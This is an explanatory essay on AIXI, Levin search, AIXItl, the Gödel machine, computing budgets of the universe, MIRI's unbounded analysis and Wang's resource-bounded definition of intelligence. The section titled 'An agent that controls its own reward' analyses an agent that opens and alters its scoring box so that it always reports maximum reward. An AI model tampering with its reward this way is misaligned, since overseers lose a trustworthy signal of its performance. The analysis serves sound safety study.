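| Endless life, rewritten formula | At most one level above | Limit-computable |

A problem one level above limit-computable would be limit-computable for a machine that could solve the halting problem for ordinary programs. The entries are upper bounds. Leike and Hutter proved that the endless version with the original formula can lie above limit-computable even with a margin, but only for specially constructed universal machines.

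AIXI is uncomputable because it has to weigh every program that might be the environment, not because it has to plan. If an agent already knows its environment, and that environment is computable and never ends, a finite calculation can find a policy within any chosen margin of the best.

Given unlimited extra memory, a near-optimal, limit-computable version of AIXI could start running on a laptop today, but nobody would ever know whether its current choice was good. A finite design eventually stops calculating, and the user can see that it has finished.

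### Levin search

Levin search is a method for solving any problem whose answers are easy to check. For example, finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,633 takes some work, but checking the answer, 89 and 97, takes only one multiplication. Leonid Levin published the method in 1973 (Chedid, 2017, *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems*).

*The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (Hutter, 2002) describes Levin search, in which a computer runs all programs side by side and gives each program of length ℓ a share 2^(−ℓ) of its time. Solomonoff's prior uses the same weights to assign probabilities. Whenever a program prints something, the computer checks whether the output solves the problem, and it stops at the first correct answer.

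There are infinitely many programs, but the computer can give each of them a turn. In one simple schedule, the first program runs on every second step, the second program runs on every second remaining step, and so on. The order begins 1, 2, 1, 3, 1, 2, 1, 4.

Suppose a 20-bit program solves the problem in 1,000 steps, including the check. It gets one step in every 2^20, or 1,048,576, so Levin search finds the answer after at most

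2^20 × 1,000 ≈ 1.05 billion steps.

A modern processor takes about a second to run a billion steps. A 40-bit solver with the same running time would take the search about 10^15 steps, or roughly two weeks on the same processor, and a 100-bit solver would take about 10^33. Each extra bit doubles the number of steps, so a program that is ten bits longer has to run more than 1,024 times faster for the search to finish sooner. Someone who already had the 20-bit solver would run it for 1,000 steps, and the search needs the rest of the billion only because the right program isn't known in advance.

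That slowdown factor does not grow with the problem. If the same solver needs a million steps to factor a larger number, Levin search needs about a trillion, which is still about a million times as many. Computer scientists often ignore constant factors when they compare methods, and by that standard Levin search is as fast as the fastest solver. Hutter warns that ignoring them can be severely misleading, since the usual notation omits even a factor of 10^42.

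Hutter's paper also gives a method that replaces the large factor with a factor of 5. The method spends 10 per cent of its time searching all possible proofs for programs that provably solve the problem within a provable time limit. It spends another 10 per cent calculating those limits for the case at hand, and 80 per cent running whichever program currently has the lowest limit. The drawback is a one-off delay that doubles with every bit of the proof. If the shortest proof for a good program is 1,000 bits long, the number of steps in that delay has more than 300 digits.

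Hutter points out that Levin search does not fit reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards. Levin search needs a quick way to check whether a solution is correct. In the two-lever example, if an agent pulls the left lever and earns 1, no quick check can establish that left was the best choice given what the agent knew.

### AIXItl

AIXItl is Hutter's finite substitute for AIXI. He first described the idea in 2000, in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, where he compared it to monkeys at typewriters, one of which eventually produces Shakespeare. If some program of at most l bits behaves intelligently, a computer that runs every program up to that length will run it. The hard part is identifying that program in limited time, with no quick way to check each candidate.

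Hutter first considered a simpler design, which limits the length and running time of the environments and then searches ahead as AIXI does. He rejected it because the resulting agent is guaranteed only to match other agents that plan by brute force, and such agents play chess very poorly when given a reasonable amount of time. He therefore let the computer search through policies, which can use any method.

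Each of these programs must output an action and a rating, which estimates the future reward the program can expect under the universal prior. A useless program could otherwise give all its actions enormous ratings, so AIXItl admits only programs with a proof that their ratings are never too high. Such proofs exist because the total weight of the matching programs can only rise as the computer runs more of them, so a program can stop early and use the partial total as a safe lower estimate.

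The user chooses three limits: l for program length, t for running time per decision, and P for proof length. (Hutter writes the last as l with a subscript P.) The agent then works as follows.

1. Write out every string of P bits, and keep each one that is a valid proof that some program never rates itself too highly.
2. Discard the programs longer than l bits.
3. Run each remaining program on the history so far. If a program gives no answer within t steps, stop it and set its rating to 0.
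4. Take the action with the highest rating.
5. Receive the next observation and reward, and go back to step 3.

Suppose the two lever worlds were the only possible environments, with three pulls left. A program that always pulls left has an expected reward of 3, and its proven rating could also be 3. A program that tries the right lever first has an expected reward of 3.4. If its highest proven rating is only 2.5, AIXItl follows the program that always pulls left, even though that program's expected reward is lower.

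Hutter's optimality theorem compares AIXItl with every program that is at most l bits long, answers within t steps, and has a proof of at most P bits that its ratings are never too high. After every possible history, AIXItl's rating is at least as high as that of any such program. Hutter describes AIXItl as "effectively more or equally intelligent" than all these programs. The word "effectively" matters because the theorem compares proven ratings, not the rewards the agents go on to earn.

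Hutter lists several gaps that follow from this. A program may act well but need far too long to justify its actions. Its ratings may be accurate but have no proof, or only a very long one. AIXItl can also switch to a different program at every step, and a program that takes over halfway may be unable to continue its predecessor's plan. Hutter compares this to taking over another player's chess game.

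Each decision takes on the order of t × 2^l steps. Before the first decision, the computer must check all the proofs, which takes on the order of P² × 2^P steps. This check happens only once, but it usually takes far more steps than a decision because a proof about a program tends to be much longer than the program. Hutter expects AIXItl's behaviour to approach AIXI's as all three limits grow, but he does not state this as a theorem.

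### The Gödel machine

Levin search and AIXItl never change their own method of searching. In 2003 the German computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a design that can rewrite any part of itself, including the part that searches for improvements. He named it the Gödel machine after the logician Kurt Gödel, who had shown how statements in a formal system can refer to the system itself. Genewein and colleagues list it among the alternative theories prompted by AIXI's limitations.

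The machine starts with two programs that share its time. One deals with the environment and can be any ordinary problem-solver. The other searches for proofs, using axioms that describe the hardware, the machine's initial code, the reward the machine should maximise, and whatever the designer knows about the environment. This second program looks for new code together with a proof that switching to that code now will bring more expected reward than leaving the machine as it is. When it finds both, the machine switches to the new code.

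Suppose a faster routine would save one step on each task, but installing it takes 100 steps. If the machine has 1,000 tasks left, switching saves 900 steps. If it has only 50 left, switching wastes 50 steps, and no valid proof will show that the machine should switch. The proof must also show that waiting would not be better. If the machine waits, it keeps searching and might find a better rewrite later, and the value of that possibility counts against switching now. Schmidhuber concluded that every rewrite the machine makes is the best available choice if the axioms are true.

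Unlike AIXItl, a Gödel machine can start acting at once, because its first problem-solver needs no proof. Improving itself may take huge resources, however. The time needed to search through all possible proofs doubles with each additional bit of proof length, so the machine may reach the end of its life without finding a single rewrite. Some helpful rewrites may also have no proof at all, because of Gödel's incompleteness theorem, and the machine ignores those. Engineers mostly improve learning systems by trying a change and measuring the result. A Gödel machine could accept such a change only if its axioms allowed it to prove that the measurement justified it.

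### How much the universe could compute

The physicist Seth Lloyd, in *Computational capacity of the universe*, estimated how many operations the universe can have performed since it began. He started from a theorem of quantum mechanics by which a system with energy E can perform at most 2E/(πħ) operations per second, where ħ is Planck's reduced constant. He then counted all the matter near enough for its light to have reached us as energy available for computing. Leaving out small numerical factors, the total is

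ρ × c⁵ × T⁴ / ħ,

where ρ is the density of the universe, c is the speed of light and T is the age of the universe. Lloyd used a density of 10^(−27) kilograms per cubic metre and an age of 10 billion years. With these figures the formula gives about 2 × 10^119, which he rounds to 10^120.

His second formula squares the age measured in Planck times (the shortest time that plays a role in current physics, about 5 × 10^(−44) seconds), which gives about 3 × 10^121 for the same age. The two results differ by a factor of about 150, so the estimate is good only to within a few powers of ten. *The Observer World* (2026) gives a figure of about 10^121. The discrepancy hardly matters for AIXItl, because a budget 150 times larger lets it cover programs only seven bits longer.

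Suppose AIXItl allows each program a billion steps per decision, which a laptop could run in about a second. Dividing 10^120 by 10^9 leaves 10^111 programs, which is between 2^368 and 2^369. All the computation in the history of the universe would therefore be enough for one decision over programs of up to 368 bits, the length of 46 characters of plain text. Cutting the time limit to a single step would add 30 bits to that length.

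This calculation leaves out the work of checking proofs. If checking a proof of P bits took P² steps, the entire budget would be enough to check all proofs of up to about 381 bits, and each proof must include a description of the program it is about. AIXItl also needs memory to store the state of every program, because it pauses them between decisions and resumes them later. Lloyd estimates that matter can hold about 10^90 bits. At one bit per program, that is enough for all programs of up to 298 bits.

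Allowing much more computation changes the conclusion little. Katz and Kotler (2026), in *Probing the Planck scale with quantum computation*, imagine a universe packed as densely as possible with classical computing elements, a Planck length apart and each working once per Planck time. They calculate a total of about 2^806 operations, or roughly 10^243. Their figure exceeds Lloyd's because the available energy limits the quantum operations he counts. In their most generous case, every computing event also takes direct input from all the earlier events that could have influenced it, and the total reaches about 2^1609.

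Lloyd and Reilly (2025) estimate in *Natural Intelligence* that all the digital processors on Earth together perform between 10^20 and 10^22 operations per second. The table uses the higher figure.

| Computing budget | Operations | Programs covered in one AIXItl decision |
|---|---|---|
| Every processor on Earth for a year (Lloyd and Reilly) | 3 × 10^29 | up to 68 bits (8 bytes) |
| The universe so far (Lloyd) | 10^120 | up to 368 bits (46 bytes) |
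| A universe packed with classical computers (Katz and Kotler) | 2^806 | up to 776 bits (97 bytes) |
| The same, with every event linked to all earlier ones | 2^1609 | up to 1,579 bits (197 bytes) |

Quantum computers would not make the design practical. For a blind search through a list of candidates, the best possible quantum method still needs about the square root of the number of trials. That would roughly double the length of the programs in Lloyd's row, to 737 bits or 92 bytes. Katz and Kotler count a machine with n error-corrected quantum bits as worth at least 2^n classical operations, so one with about 1,600 would exceed the total for their most generous universe. But their count measures the work a classical computer would need to imitate the machine, and not every task speeds up that much.

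AIXItl is therefore computable, but it cannot be built for any interesting value of l. Hutter says that a direct implementation is possible, at best, for toy environments. Researchers have built small working approximations of AIXI, but these do not search through all programs.

### What infinite and finite designs can teach

An infinite design gives an upper bound and shows which difficulties remain when computation is unlimited. Hutter's example is a message encrypted with RSA, a common method that is secure because large numbers are hard to factor. AIXI can decrypt the message easily. The rule for recovering it is short (factor the public key and apply a simple formula), so AIXI needs very few observations to learn it. A real computer would take an impractical amount of time to factor the key. Ignoring computational limits separates the information an agent needs from the computation it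 has to do, and Hutter regards this separation as one of the theory's key insights.

However, an uncomputable agent doesn't show whether any machine could do the same. AIXItl is somewhat better evidence because it is an explicit algorithm that finishes each decision. Hutter concludes that he has reduced the problem of AI to "(mere) computational questions", but this holds only under the conditions of his theorem. If a program of a given length and speed outperforms people and can justify its choices with a short enough proof, AIXItl will match its ratings. The theorem does not establish whether such a program exists, how long it would be or what methods it would use.

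The finite design's computation time is t × 2^l, where t is the time that one policy needs and 2^l comes from having to try every policy. Hutter thinks t can be reasonable. He thinks removing the factor 2^l without losing generality will almost certainly be very difficult.

Evolution suggests that intelligence itself does not require that much computation. Lloyd and Reilly estimate that life on Earth has carried out between 10^50 and 10^52 molecular operations, counting each chemical bond that a living thing makes or breaks. The same number of computing steps would let AIXItl make one decision over programs of at most 142 bits, or less than 18 bytes, whereas the human genome holds several billion bits. Evolution made small changes to organisms that already worked, without trying every genome of that length and with no assurance of finding the best one. AIXItl needs so much computation because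 its guarantee covers every program up to a certain size, and a designer who does not need the guarantee may not need that much computation.

Hutter raised a less encouraging possibility about evolution. It may have stored information in human genes that guides our reasoning and that a short algorithm could not rediscover in any reasonable time. If so, engineers could still copy that information from genes or brains, but they could not derive an efficient AI from a simple definition of intelligence.

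Goertzel saw infinite and finite designs as points on one scale. In an essay published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies in December 2010, he called Hutter's approach a "meta-AI-design" because it specifies only that the agent should search through all the ways it could behave. A mind with few resources has to rely on specialised techniques. As its resources grow, he suggested, it can rely more on searching all the possibilities, and its biases become less likely to make it miss the best solution. Real minds might thus approach Hutter's ideal. He was not sure this was the best way to think about AIXI. His main interest in the essay was an analogous design for a society with practically unlimited land and people.

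Whether he is right depends on what is being searched. Chess programs do play better when they can look further ahead, but they search only the legal moves of one game and use specialised methods to judge the positions they reach. AIXItl searches all programs up to a set length, so even if computing power grew tenfold every year, it could lengthen its programs by only about 3.3 bits a year, or one character of text every two and a half years. Genewein and colleagues likewise argue that brute-force approximations of AIXI are certain to improve with more computing power but need very rapidly growing amounts of it for steady gains in intelligence. Searching all programs could therefore replace specialised methods only on the smallest problems.

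## Unlimited computing power as a test of whether a problem is understood

A design that nobody can run may still show whether researchers know what they are trying to build. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that works on making smarter-than-human AI safe, use imagined designs with infinite resources as this kind of test. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, and Nate Soares, its director in 2015, argue that anyone who cannot say how to solve a problem with unlimited computing power is confused about the problem itself and is not ready to look for an efficient solution.

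An unbounded solution is a program that would work with unlimited computing power, and unbounded analysis is the study of such programs. In a comment on *Infinite data compute arguments in alignment*, AI researcher Abram Demski names an essay by Yudkowsky as the standard reference on the method.

Any program that works on a real computer would also work on an infinitely powerful one, so someone who has no program for the infinitely powerful computer has none for the real one either. This argument is valid, but having a program is not the same as understanding it. A trained neural network can solve a problem even though its makers cannot explain how, so passing the test does not guarantee much insight, and failing it is more informative.

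### The diamond maker

*MIRI's Approach* (Soares, writing as So8res, 2015) gives an example of a problem that fails the test. The task is to program a Jupiter-sized computer, connected to the internet and to robotic factories, to make as much diamond as possible, where diamond means carbon atoms that are each bonded to four other carbon atoms. Soares says that nobody knows how to write this program, even with all that computing power.

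He contrasts this with an indestructible box that shows pictures, asks questions about them and scores the answers. A finite relative of AIXI that uses programs up to some length as its hypotheses about the box could do very well. It never has to look inside a program, because it only needs each program's predicted score for each possible answer.

A machine whose goal is to produce diamond receives no outside signal that scores it on diamond, so it has to work out from its own model of the world how much diamond each possible future contains. But a program that predicts observations well may have no part that is recognisable as a carbon atom. The model may also change. It might treat atoms as basic at first and later replace them with protons, neutrons and electrons, and the machine would still have to pursue the same goal.

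Soares therefore divides the open problems in AI into those that people could solve by brute force but not yet in practice, and those that nobody could solve even by brute force. In 2015, he put computer vision and language in the first group. Practical programs were then still far from solving either, but deep learning has since made great progress on both. MIRI chose to work on problems in the second group that mathematicians could make progress on, that other AI researchers were unlikely to take up, and that people could not safely leave to a machine.

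### Poe, Shannon and chess

The main historical example is computer chess. In 1836, Edgar Allan Poe wrote an essay about the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing machine. He correctly concluded that a person was hiding inside it, partly from its construction and partly from a general argument that no machine could play chess. He reasoned that each step in a calculating machine such as Charles Babbage's follows necessarily from the one before, whereas no chess move follows necessarily from the last, because the opponent is free to choose. So he believed that gears could not determine the play, and he thought this could be proved mathematically.

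Poe saw the difficulty that possible continuations multiply, but he lacked the idea of a machine that goes through all of them. The American mathematician Claude Shannon supplied it in 1950. The machine marks each position in which the game is over as won, lost or drawn, then works backwards. A position is won for the player to move if at least one move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent. It is lost if every move leads to a position that is won for the opponent, and otherwise it is drawn. Continuing back to the current position gives a perfect move. Every step of the calculation follows necessarily from the one before, as in Babbage's machine, even though the opponent can still choose freely.

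The search of all chess games is finite if a game counts as drawn after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. The sixteen pawns can make at most six moves each, for a total of 96, and at most thirty pieces can be captured. The count can therefore restart at most 126 times, so no game can last longer than about 6,350 moves. Shannon estimated that there are about 10^120 possible games, roughly the number of operations that Lloyd calculated for the history of the universe.

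Shannon also described an imperfect method that needs far less computing. The machine looks only a few moves ahead and estimates how good each position is, for instance by counting the pieces. Even so, 47 years passed before IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997.

Programmers needed faster hardware, better ways to judge positions and several new ideas about searching, including alpha-beta pruning. Suppose a player has found a move that guarantees at least a draw and is now checking another. If the first reply examined lets the opponent win, the player can reject the new move without looking at any other reply. Pruning gives the same result as a full search. If every position offers 30 moves, looking two moves ahead for each side means judging 810,000 final positions. With pruning, 1,799 are enough if the program examines the best moves first.

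Shannon's exhaustive search defined perfect play and showed that searching could find it, but left open how to search well. Yudkowsky thinks Shannon had an easier time than Poe mainly because Alonzo Church and Alan Turing had worked out the nature of computation in the meantime. He grants that Poe might also have found the idea by building a machine to check which moves are legal, but thinks this would have been slower.

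Soares sees Hutter and Legg's work as a similar advance for agents that learn from rewards. He reports that DeepMind's founders named the completion of Legg's thesis as one of four signs that the time was right to start working on AGI.

A commenter, gjm, responding to *A Semitechnical Introductory Dialogue on Solomonoff Induction* (Yudkowsky, 2021), doubts that the cases of Shannon and Solomonoff are so similar. Shannon's short search could run on a machine that people could build, and a machine that plays chess badly but beats some beginners is enough to refute Poe. Solomonoff's method needs infinite computing power, and even a finite version needs too much to do anything useful. Someone who doubts that a machine can learn about the world in general can therefore reply that no possible technology could run Solomonoff's method.

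Gjm suggests dividing progress into stages according to how much computing a solution needs. Chess and AIXI provide examples of each.

| Computing power needed | Example |
|---|---|
| Infinite | AIXI |
| Finite, but far more than the universe could supply | AIXItl with programs of 1,000 bits |
| Roughly what the universe could supply | Shannon's exhaustive chess search |
| Many times more than anyone has | Shannon's short search, extended to grandmaster strength, in 1950 |
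| Realistic | Deep Blue |

Gjm thinks that moving from one stage to the next may take as much new understanding as getting from no idea to an infinite solution. On this view, AIXI was one of several advances, and possibly not the largest. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2011) argues that how efficiently something can be computed matters philosophically as well as practically, because it bears on questions such as the nature of mathematical knowledge and the problem of induction. If he is right, someone who has only an infinite solution does not yet fully understand the problem.

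### Solutions that miss the difficulty

Yudkowsky warns that an unbounded solution can be worthless because it assumes away the hard part of the problem, and says that one sign of this mistake is a paper that was too easy to write. His example is an agent that builds a successor and wants it to keep the same goals. With enough computing power, the agent could simulate the successor exactly and approve it if the results were good. But an agent has to be larger than anything it simulates exactly, so it could approve only successors smaller than itself. Each generation would then be weaker than the last, which defeats the purpose of self-improvement.

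His remedy is to state what the easy solution left out and make it a new requirement. The agent must be able to approve a successor without knowing its exact actions, much as a chess player can expect a grandmaster to win without predicting the moves. In the next version of the problem, the agent searches for a proof that its successor will behave well. This also needs an impractical amount of computing, but it reveals a puzzle. Results related to Gödel's theorem show that a consistent formal system generally cannot prove that its own proofs are reliable, so an agent that acts only on proofs has trouble trusting a successor that reasons in the same way.

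The puzzle may only affect agents that reason by formal proof. In 2016, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy asked twelve anonymous reviewers to assess recent MIRI papers. One expected real agents to rely on heuristics, or rules of thumb, and doubted that the problem would matter to them. In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, Soares (2016) replied that heuristics which approximate something that wouldn't work will probably not work well either. That is reasonable if the heuristics approximate a proof-based agent, which is what the reviewer doubted. Soares also agreed with another reviewer that sound probabilistic reasoning would probably avoid the difficulty, and noted that people more or less trust themselves most of the time.

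Soares described MIRI's method as starting with ideals such as Solomonoff's and "working inwards". When a reviewer complained that one of MIRI's algorithms was far too slow because it ran through all proofs, Soares replied that the existing ideals were uncomputable, so an algorithm that was computable but very slow was progress.

An undefined term can also hide the hard part of a problem. Yudkowsky imagines a philosopher who claims that an ideal chess program should choose the move with the greatest "ideal goodness" and gives this quantity a symbol. A programmer writes the code that displays the board and accepts moves, using random numbers as placeholders for goodness, but then has no code to replace them with. Shannon's method avoids this problem because working backwards from the end of the game determines the value of every move.

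A theorist modeling an agent that can damage its own hardware might add a term to its expected reward for "all effects on the agent itself" without specifying how to calculate it. The formula would look complete, but nobody could turn it into a program. Researchers have to notice this gap on paper, because unbounded programs are impossible to run and so can't be tested.

### Infinite algorithms as limits of finite ones

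Infinite computing power can also create problems that no real machine would have. Commenters discussed this in 2015 under *FAI Research Constraints and AGI Side Effects* (Gooen and Shovelain). One of them, jessicat, described much of MIRI's research as looking for ways to make AI safe if one had a hypercomputer. Another objected that starting from that assumption mostly leads to paradoxes. Jessicat replied that "the unbounded algorithm should be a limit of bounded algorithms," meaning that finite programs should be able to come as close to it as anyone likes, given enough computing power. Jessicat's examples included Solomonoff's method and finding a proof of a statement if one exists.

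The condition rules out Steinhart's machine that marks and erases the same cell forever, since its finite stages never settle. Among the versions of AIXI, Leike and Hutter's rewritten formula meets the condition if the agent only has to be nearly optimal, but the original formula for an agent with an infinite lifetime can fail it. Meeting the condition does not guarantee that anyone can tell how close a finite program has come to the limit, because limit-computable answers settle without any sign that they have.

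Even a well-behaved series of finite agents can have a bad limit. In the earlier example, a button is worth more the longer an agent waits to press it. An agent with n steps available waits until the last one and earns n/(n + 1). As n grows, its earnings approach 1, but its behaviour approaches waiting forever, which earns 0. The condition would be safer if it also required the limit to perform about as well as the finite agents leading to it.

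The commenter who objected to hypercomputers drew a similar lesson from the physicist E. T. Jaynes, who held that paradoxes often arise when people take limits to infinity too early. The commenter preferred to start with finite computing power and let it grow only in the last step.

### An agent that controls its own reward

Yudkowsky (2015) uses AIXI as a standard example of both unbounded analysis and an agent that seizes control of its reward signal. The problem arises once the box that scores answers is no longer indestructible. Suppose honest answers score an average of 0.9, and the agent could instead use the time of ten questions to open the box and alter it so that it always gives 1. With 1,000 questions left, honest answering scores 900 and tampering scores 990, so an agent that maximises its score and is sure of success will open the box. With 50 questions left, honest answering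 scores 45 and tampering scores 40, so the agent will leave the box alone.

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau formally analysed several kinds of idealised agent with access to a device that can replace their observations. They argued that an agent that maximises reward will use the device to give itself the highest reward, but an agent that seeks knowledge will not use it, because observations it has chosen itself teach it nothing about the world.

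Parts of this argument have little to do with infinite resources. It requires that the agent's actions can affect whatever produces the reward, which is true of almost any physical device. It also requires that the agent choose its actions by the reward it predicts. AIXI does so by definition, but a bounded agent might not. Training with rewards makes rewarded actions more likely, which can produce a system that has useful habits but never plans to get reward.

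Unlimited computing power matters for finding the plan, because AIXI considers every possible series of actions and so cannot overlook a way to open the box. A bounded agent may overlook one, look too few steps ahead for tampering to be worthwhile, or judge that tampering is likely to fail. If failure means earning nothing, an agent with 1,000 questions left should tamper only if its chance of success is above 91 per cent.

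Even modest searches can find solutions that their designers never considered. The MIRI post describes a 2002 experiment in which Bird and Layzell used a simple evolutionary program to design an oscillating circuit. One of its solutions used the circuit board's tracks as a radio receiver and amplified a signal from a nearby computer, without the capacitors that human designers use. Although the program did no planning, it exploited a feature of the room that a designer could easily have left out of a simulation.

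Animal experiments also support part of the argument. In the 1950s, rats that could stimulate the reward circuits in their own brains by pressing a lever did so repeatedly, even instead of eating. This is evidence that a bounded mind will take control of its reward when doing so is easy. But the experimenters provided the lever, so the experiments don't show how often such a mind would discover the means for itself.

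### Whether the assumption misdirects the search

In the comments on *MIRI's Approach*, the user jacob_cannell suggested that large amounts of computing power might make the problem harder, because a machine with that much power would model the world so far into the future, and face so many possibilities, that a good outcome would be almost impossible to define. He proposed starting with a small model and letting the machine's knowledge and values grow together, as they do in children. So8res replied that anyone with too much computing power "can always just... not use it", so extra power could not make the problem harder.

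This is true of programs, since a larger computer can run everything that a smaller one can. But jacob_cannell said he meant the difficulty of finding the right program. Some video games, for example, simulate an infinite world by calculating only what the player needs. The computation required does not depend on the size of the world, and thinking about a gigantic computer would lead a programmer away from this solution.

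Kaj Sotala, another commenter, wrote more directly that extra computing power might not make the problem harder, but assuming unlimited power could direct researchers' attention to the wrong places. He applied this to Soares's question of how the diamond maker could keep its goal after discovering that atoms are not basic. Sotala suspected that the question came from thinking of intelligence as something like AIXI, which can replace all its rough models with a single exact one. A bounded agent has to keep several models and use the detailed ones only where the extra precision is worth the computing time, so it never has a single true model from which carbon atoms could be missing.

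In Sotala's version, the agent still has to connect "carbon atom" in its everyday model with the right arrangement of particles in the detailed one, and go on valuing the same thing whichever model it uses. Soares wanted much the same when he asked for models with several levels. They differ more over who is likely to find the answer. Sotala thought that anyone building AGI would have to solve this problem anyway, and that experiments with machine learning were the best way to do it. Soares thought that the field still lacked basic concepts. As a precedent, he pointed to the expert systems of the 1970s, which relied on large collections of improvised rules until Judea Pearl and others developed a general theory of reasoning with probabilities. In jacob_cannell's recollection, that theory replaced expert systems in only a few fields, such as medical diagnosis, and neural networks replaced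 them in most others.

The more closely the efficient solution to a problem resembles the unbounded one, the better the unbounded solution is as a starting point. Donald Hobson, another commenter on *Infinite data compute arguments in alignment*, expects most efficient and understandable algorithms to approach some simple infinite behaviour, which would make the infinite version a good first target. Chess fits this well, because Deep Blue still searched a tree of moves, but sorting a list does not. With unlimited computing power, one can try every possible order until one is correct, which for ten items means up to 3,628,800 attempts. Merge sort, a standard method, needs at most 25 comparisons, and trying every order gives no hint of how to find it.

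## The view that intelligence is the management of scarce resources

Some researchers think intelligence consists in coping with too little time, memory and knowledge. On this view, a theory that assumes unlimited resources leaves out what it is meant to explain, just as trying every possible order of a list doesn't show how to sort it efficiently. Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, has defended this view for decades.

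### Wang's definition

Wang (2019), in *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, defines intelligence as "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources". "Insufficient" is stronger than "limited". A payroll program has limited memory, but more than enough for the payroll. In his online book *A General Theory of Intelligence*, Wang explains that most AI systems likewise have enough resources for the goals their designers chose, and do not attempt anything else. When someone tries to save a file to a full disk, for example, the user has to decide what to delete, because the computer has no way of dealing with the shortage. An algorithm that needs three seconds gives no result after two, and does not improve its result if the user waits for seven.

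Pennachin and Goertzel, in *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, list five conditions from an earlier version of the definition. An intelligent system must be:

- finite, with limited computing power and storage;
- real-time, so that new tasks can arrive at any moment and every task has a deadline;
- ampliative, meaning that it makes guesses, which later evidence can refute, when nothing certain follows from what it knows;
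- open to any new knowledge it can represent, even if this conflicts with what it already believes;
- self-organised, so that it rearranges its memory to save time and space, on the assumption that the future will resemble the past.

AIXI makes guesses from incomplete evidence, so it satisfies the third condition. It fails the first two because it has infinite computing power and its environment does not change while it computes. AIXI is therefore not intelligent by Wang's definition. Pennachin and Goertzel find this conclusion unintuitive, since they hold that AIXI can solve any problem at least as effectively as any finite system. The two-lever example showed that this is true only on average.

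Wang judges definitions by four tests that the philosopher Rudolf Carnap devised for definitions of probability. A good working definition should be close to ordinary usage, exact, fruitful for research and simple. On the first test, Wang observes that most people do not see sorting lists or doing arithmetic as signs of intelligence in a program, although these are mental activities when people do them. In his view, this is because the programmer knew a complete method and the computer had the resources to carry it out, so the task needed only computation.

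Wang explains the "AI effect" in the same way. AI researchers often complain that once a program can solve a problem, people stop regarding the problem as one that requires intelligence. Wang thinks people are right to do this, because running the finished algorithm doesn't take the intelligence that finding it did. AIXI, with its infinite computer, would likewise be running a fixed formula with all the resources the formula needs.

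This account fits expertise poorly. A doctor who recognises a rare illness at a glance knows enough for that case, yet most people would call the diagnosis intelligent. *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, a reply to Wang, suggests giving slightly more weight to success at tasks, which would bring the definition closer to how people talk about animals and human experts.

Legg and Hutter had cited Wang's definition as an example of a mistaken one, because it would deny intelligence to machines with a vastly more powerful kind of computer. Wang answers in *A General Theory of Intelligence* that systems with limited resources and systems with unlimited resources have fundamentally different properties, whichever kind is called intelligent. He adds that the former do not necessarily become more like the latter as their resources grow. Sorting fits this claim, since a merge sort program never becomes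 one that tries every order, however fast the computer. Chess fits it less well, because faster computers do bring chess programs closer to a complete search.

Wang also rejects the usual defence of idealisation, that scientists must leave out some difficulties and add them back later. He accepts this method when the difficulties are separate. AI researchers have built systems that forget things when memory runs short, logics that withdraw conclusions when new evidence arrives, and "anytime" algorithms, which improve a rough answer for as long as the user will wait. But most of these systems treat one resource as scarce and assume the others are plentiful. Wang thinks these shortages are aspects of a single problem. For instance, what a system should forget depends on which questions it expects and how quickly it must answer them.

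### A score that ignores cost

*Measuring Intelligence through Games* (Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber, 2011) finds a similar gap in the universal intelligence score, which is an agent's expected reward over all computable environments. The score depends only on how the agent acts, so an agent that takes a second to choose each action scores the same as one that takes a trillion years to choose the same actions, although the slow one would never make a move in practice. Legg and Hutter designed the score this way because they wanted a definition that "places no limits on the internal workings of the agent", so that it would apply to any system that can receive information and act on it.

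Schaul and colleagues wanted a test that people could run, with games as the environments. To account for resource use, they considered adjusting an agent's reward for the resources it used, but chose to give every agent the same amount of time and count only what it achieves within that limit.

In their design, an agent first practises a game for as long as it chooses within its time budget, without its rewards counting. It then switches irreversibly to an evaluation phase, where the game restarts and the score is the average reward over the games it completes. Preferably, the game continues while the agent computes, so a slow agent passes its turn until it has decided. An agent that never switches scores zero. AIXItl would score zero with any interesting settings, because it would still be checking proofs when the time ran out.

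The ranking can depend on the time budget, since a method that learns slowly but well needs a long one, so Schaul and colleagues vary it. In a round of eight games, four have the shortest budget, two have twice that, one has four times that and one has eight times that. Later rounds double the number of games and add a longer budget. This removes the need to pick a single time limit, though short games still have the most influence on the result.

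### Goertzel's efficiency-weighted measure

Goertzel chose to divide reward by cost. He introduced the measure in *Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence* (2010), and Schaul and colleagues cite it as a simple example of the approach they reject. Goertzel (2021), in *The General Theory of General Intelligence*, gives the formula again under the name "efficient pragmatic general intelligence":

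Π(π) = Σ ν(μ) × γ(g, μ) × τ(g, μ, T) × η(Q) × V(π, μ, g, T) / Q

The sum covers every environment μ, goal g, period T and amount of resources Q.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| π | the agent |
| ν(μ) | the weight of environment μ |
| γ(g, μ) | the weight of goal g in that environment |
| τ(g, μ, T) | 1 if T is a sensible length of time for judging the goal, otherwise 0 |
| V(π, μ, g, T) | how much of the goal the agent can expect to achieve in that time |
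| Q | computing resources of all kinds, combined into one number |
| η(Q) | the probability that the agent uses Q units on this goal over this period |

Legg and Hutter's score combines the goal with the environment and uses Solomonoff's weights. Goertzel separates the two and lets the user choose both sets of weights, so the measure can favour the goals and environments that people care about. Dividing by Q accounts for the resources the agent uses. If an agent always uses the same amount of resources on a goal, its result for that goal is V/Q.

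Pennachin and Goertzel had described the idea informally as "efficient intelligence". They imagine an IQ test for computers on which one program scores 500 using 5,000 machines and another scores 100 using one machine. The first is more intelligent, but it scores only 0.1 points per machine, so the second is a thousand times more efficient. On this view, AIXI and AIXItl are highly intelligent and extremely inefficient.

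Dividing an agent's reward by the computing it uses can rank a random agent above a careful one. Suppose a careful agent uses 900 units of computing to earn a reward of 0.9, while an agent that acts at random uses one unit and earns 0.1. The careful agent scores 0.001 and the random one scores 0.1, a hundred times as much. Schaul and colleagues call the method "seriously flawed" because a "hyperactive" agent can get a high score by acting randomly and very fast.

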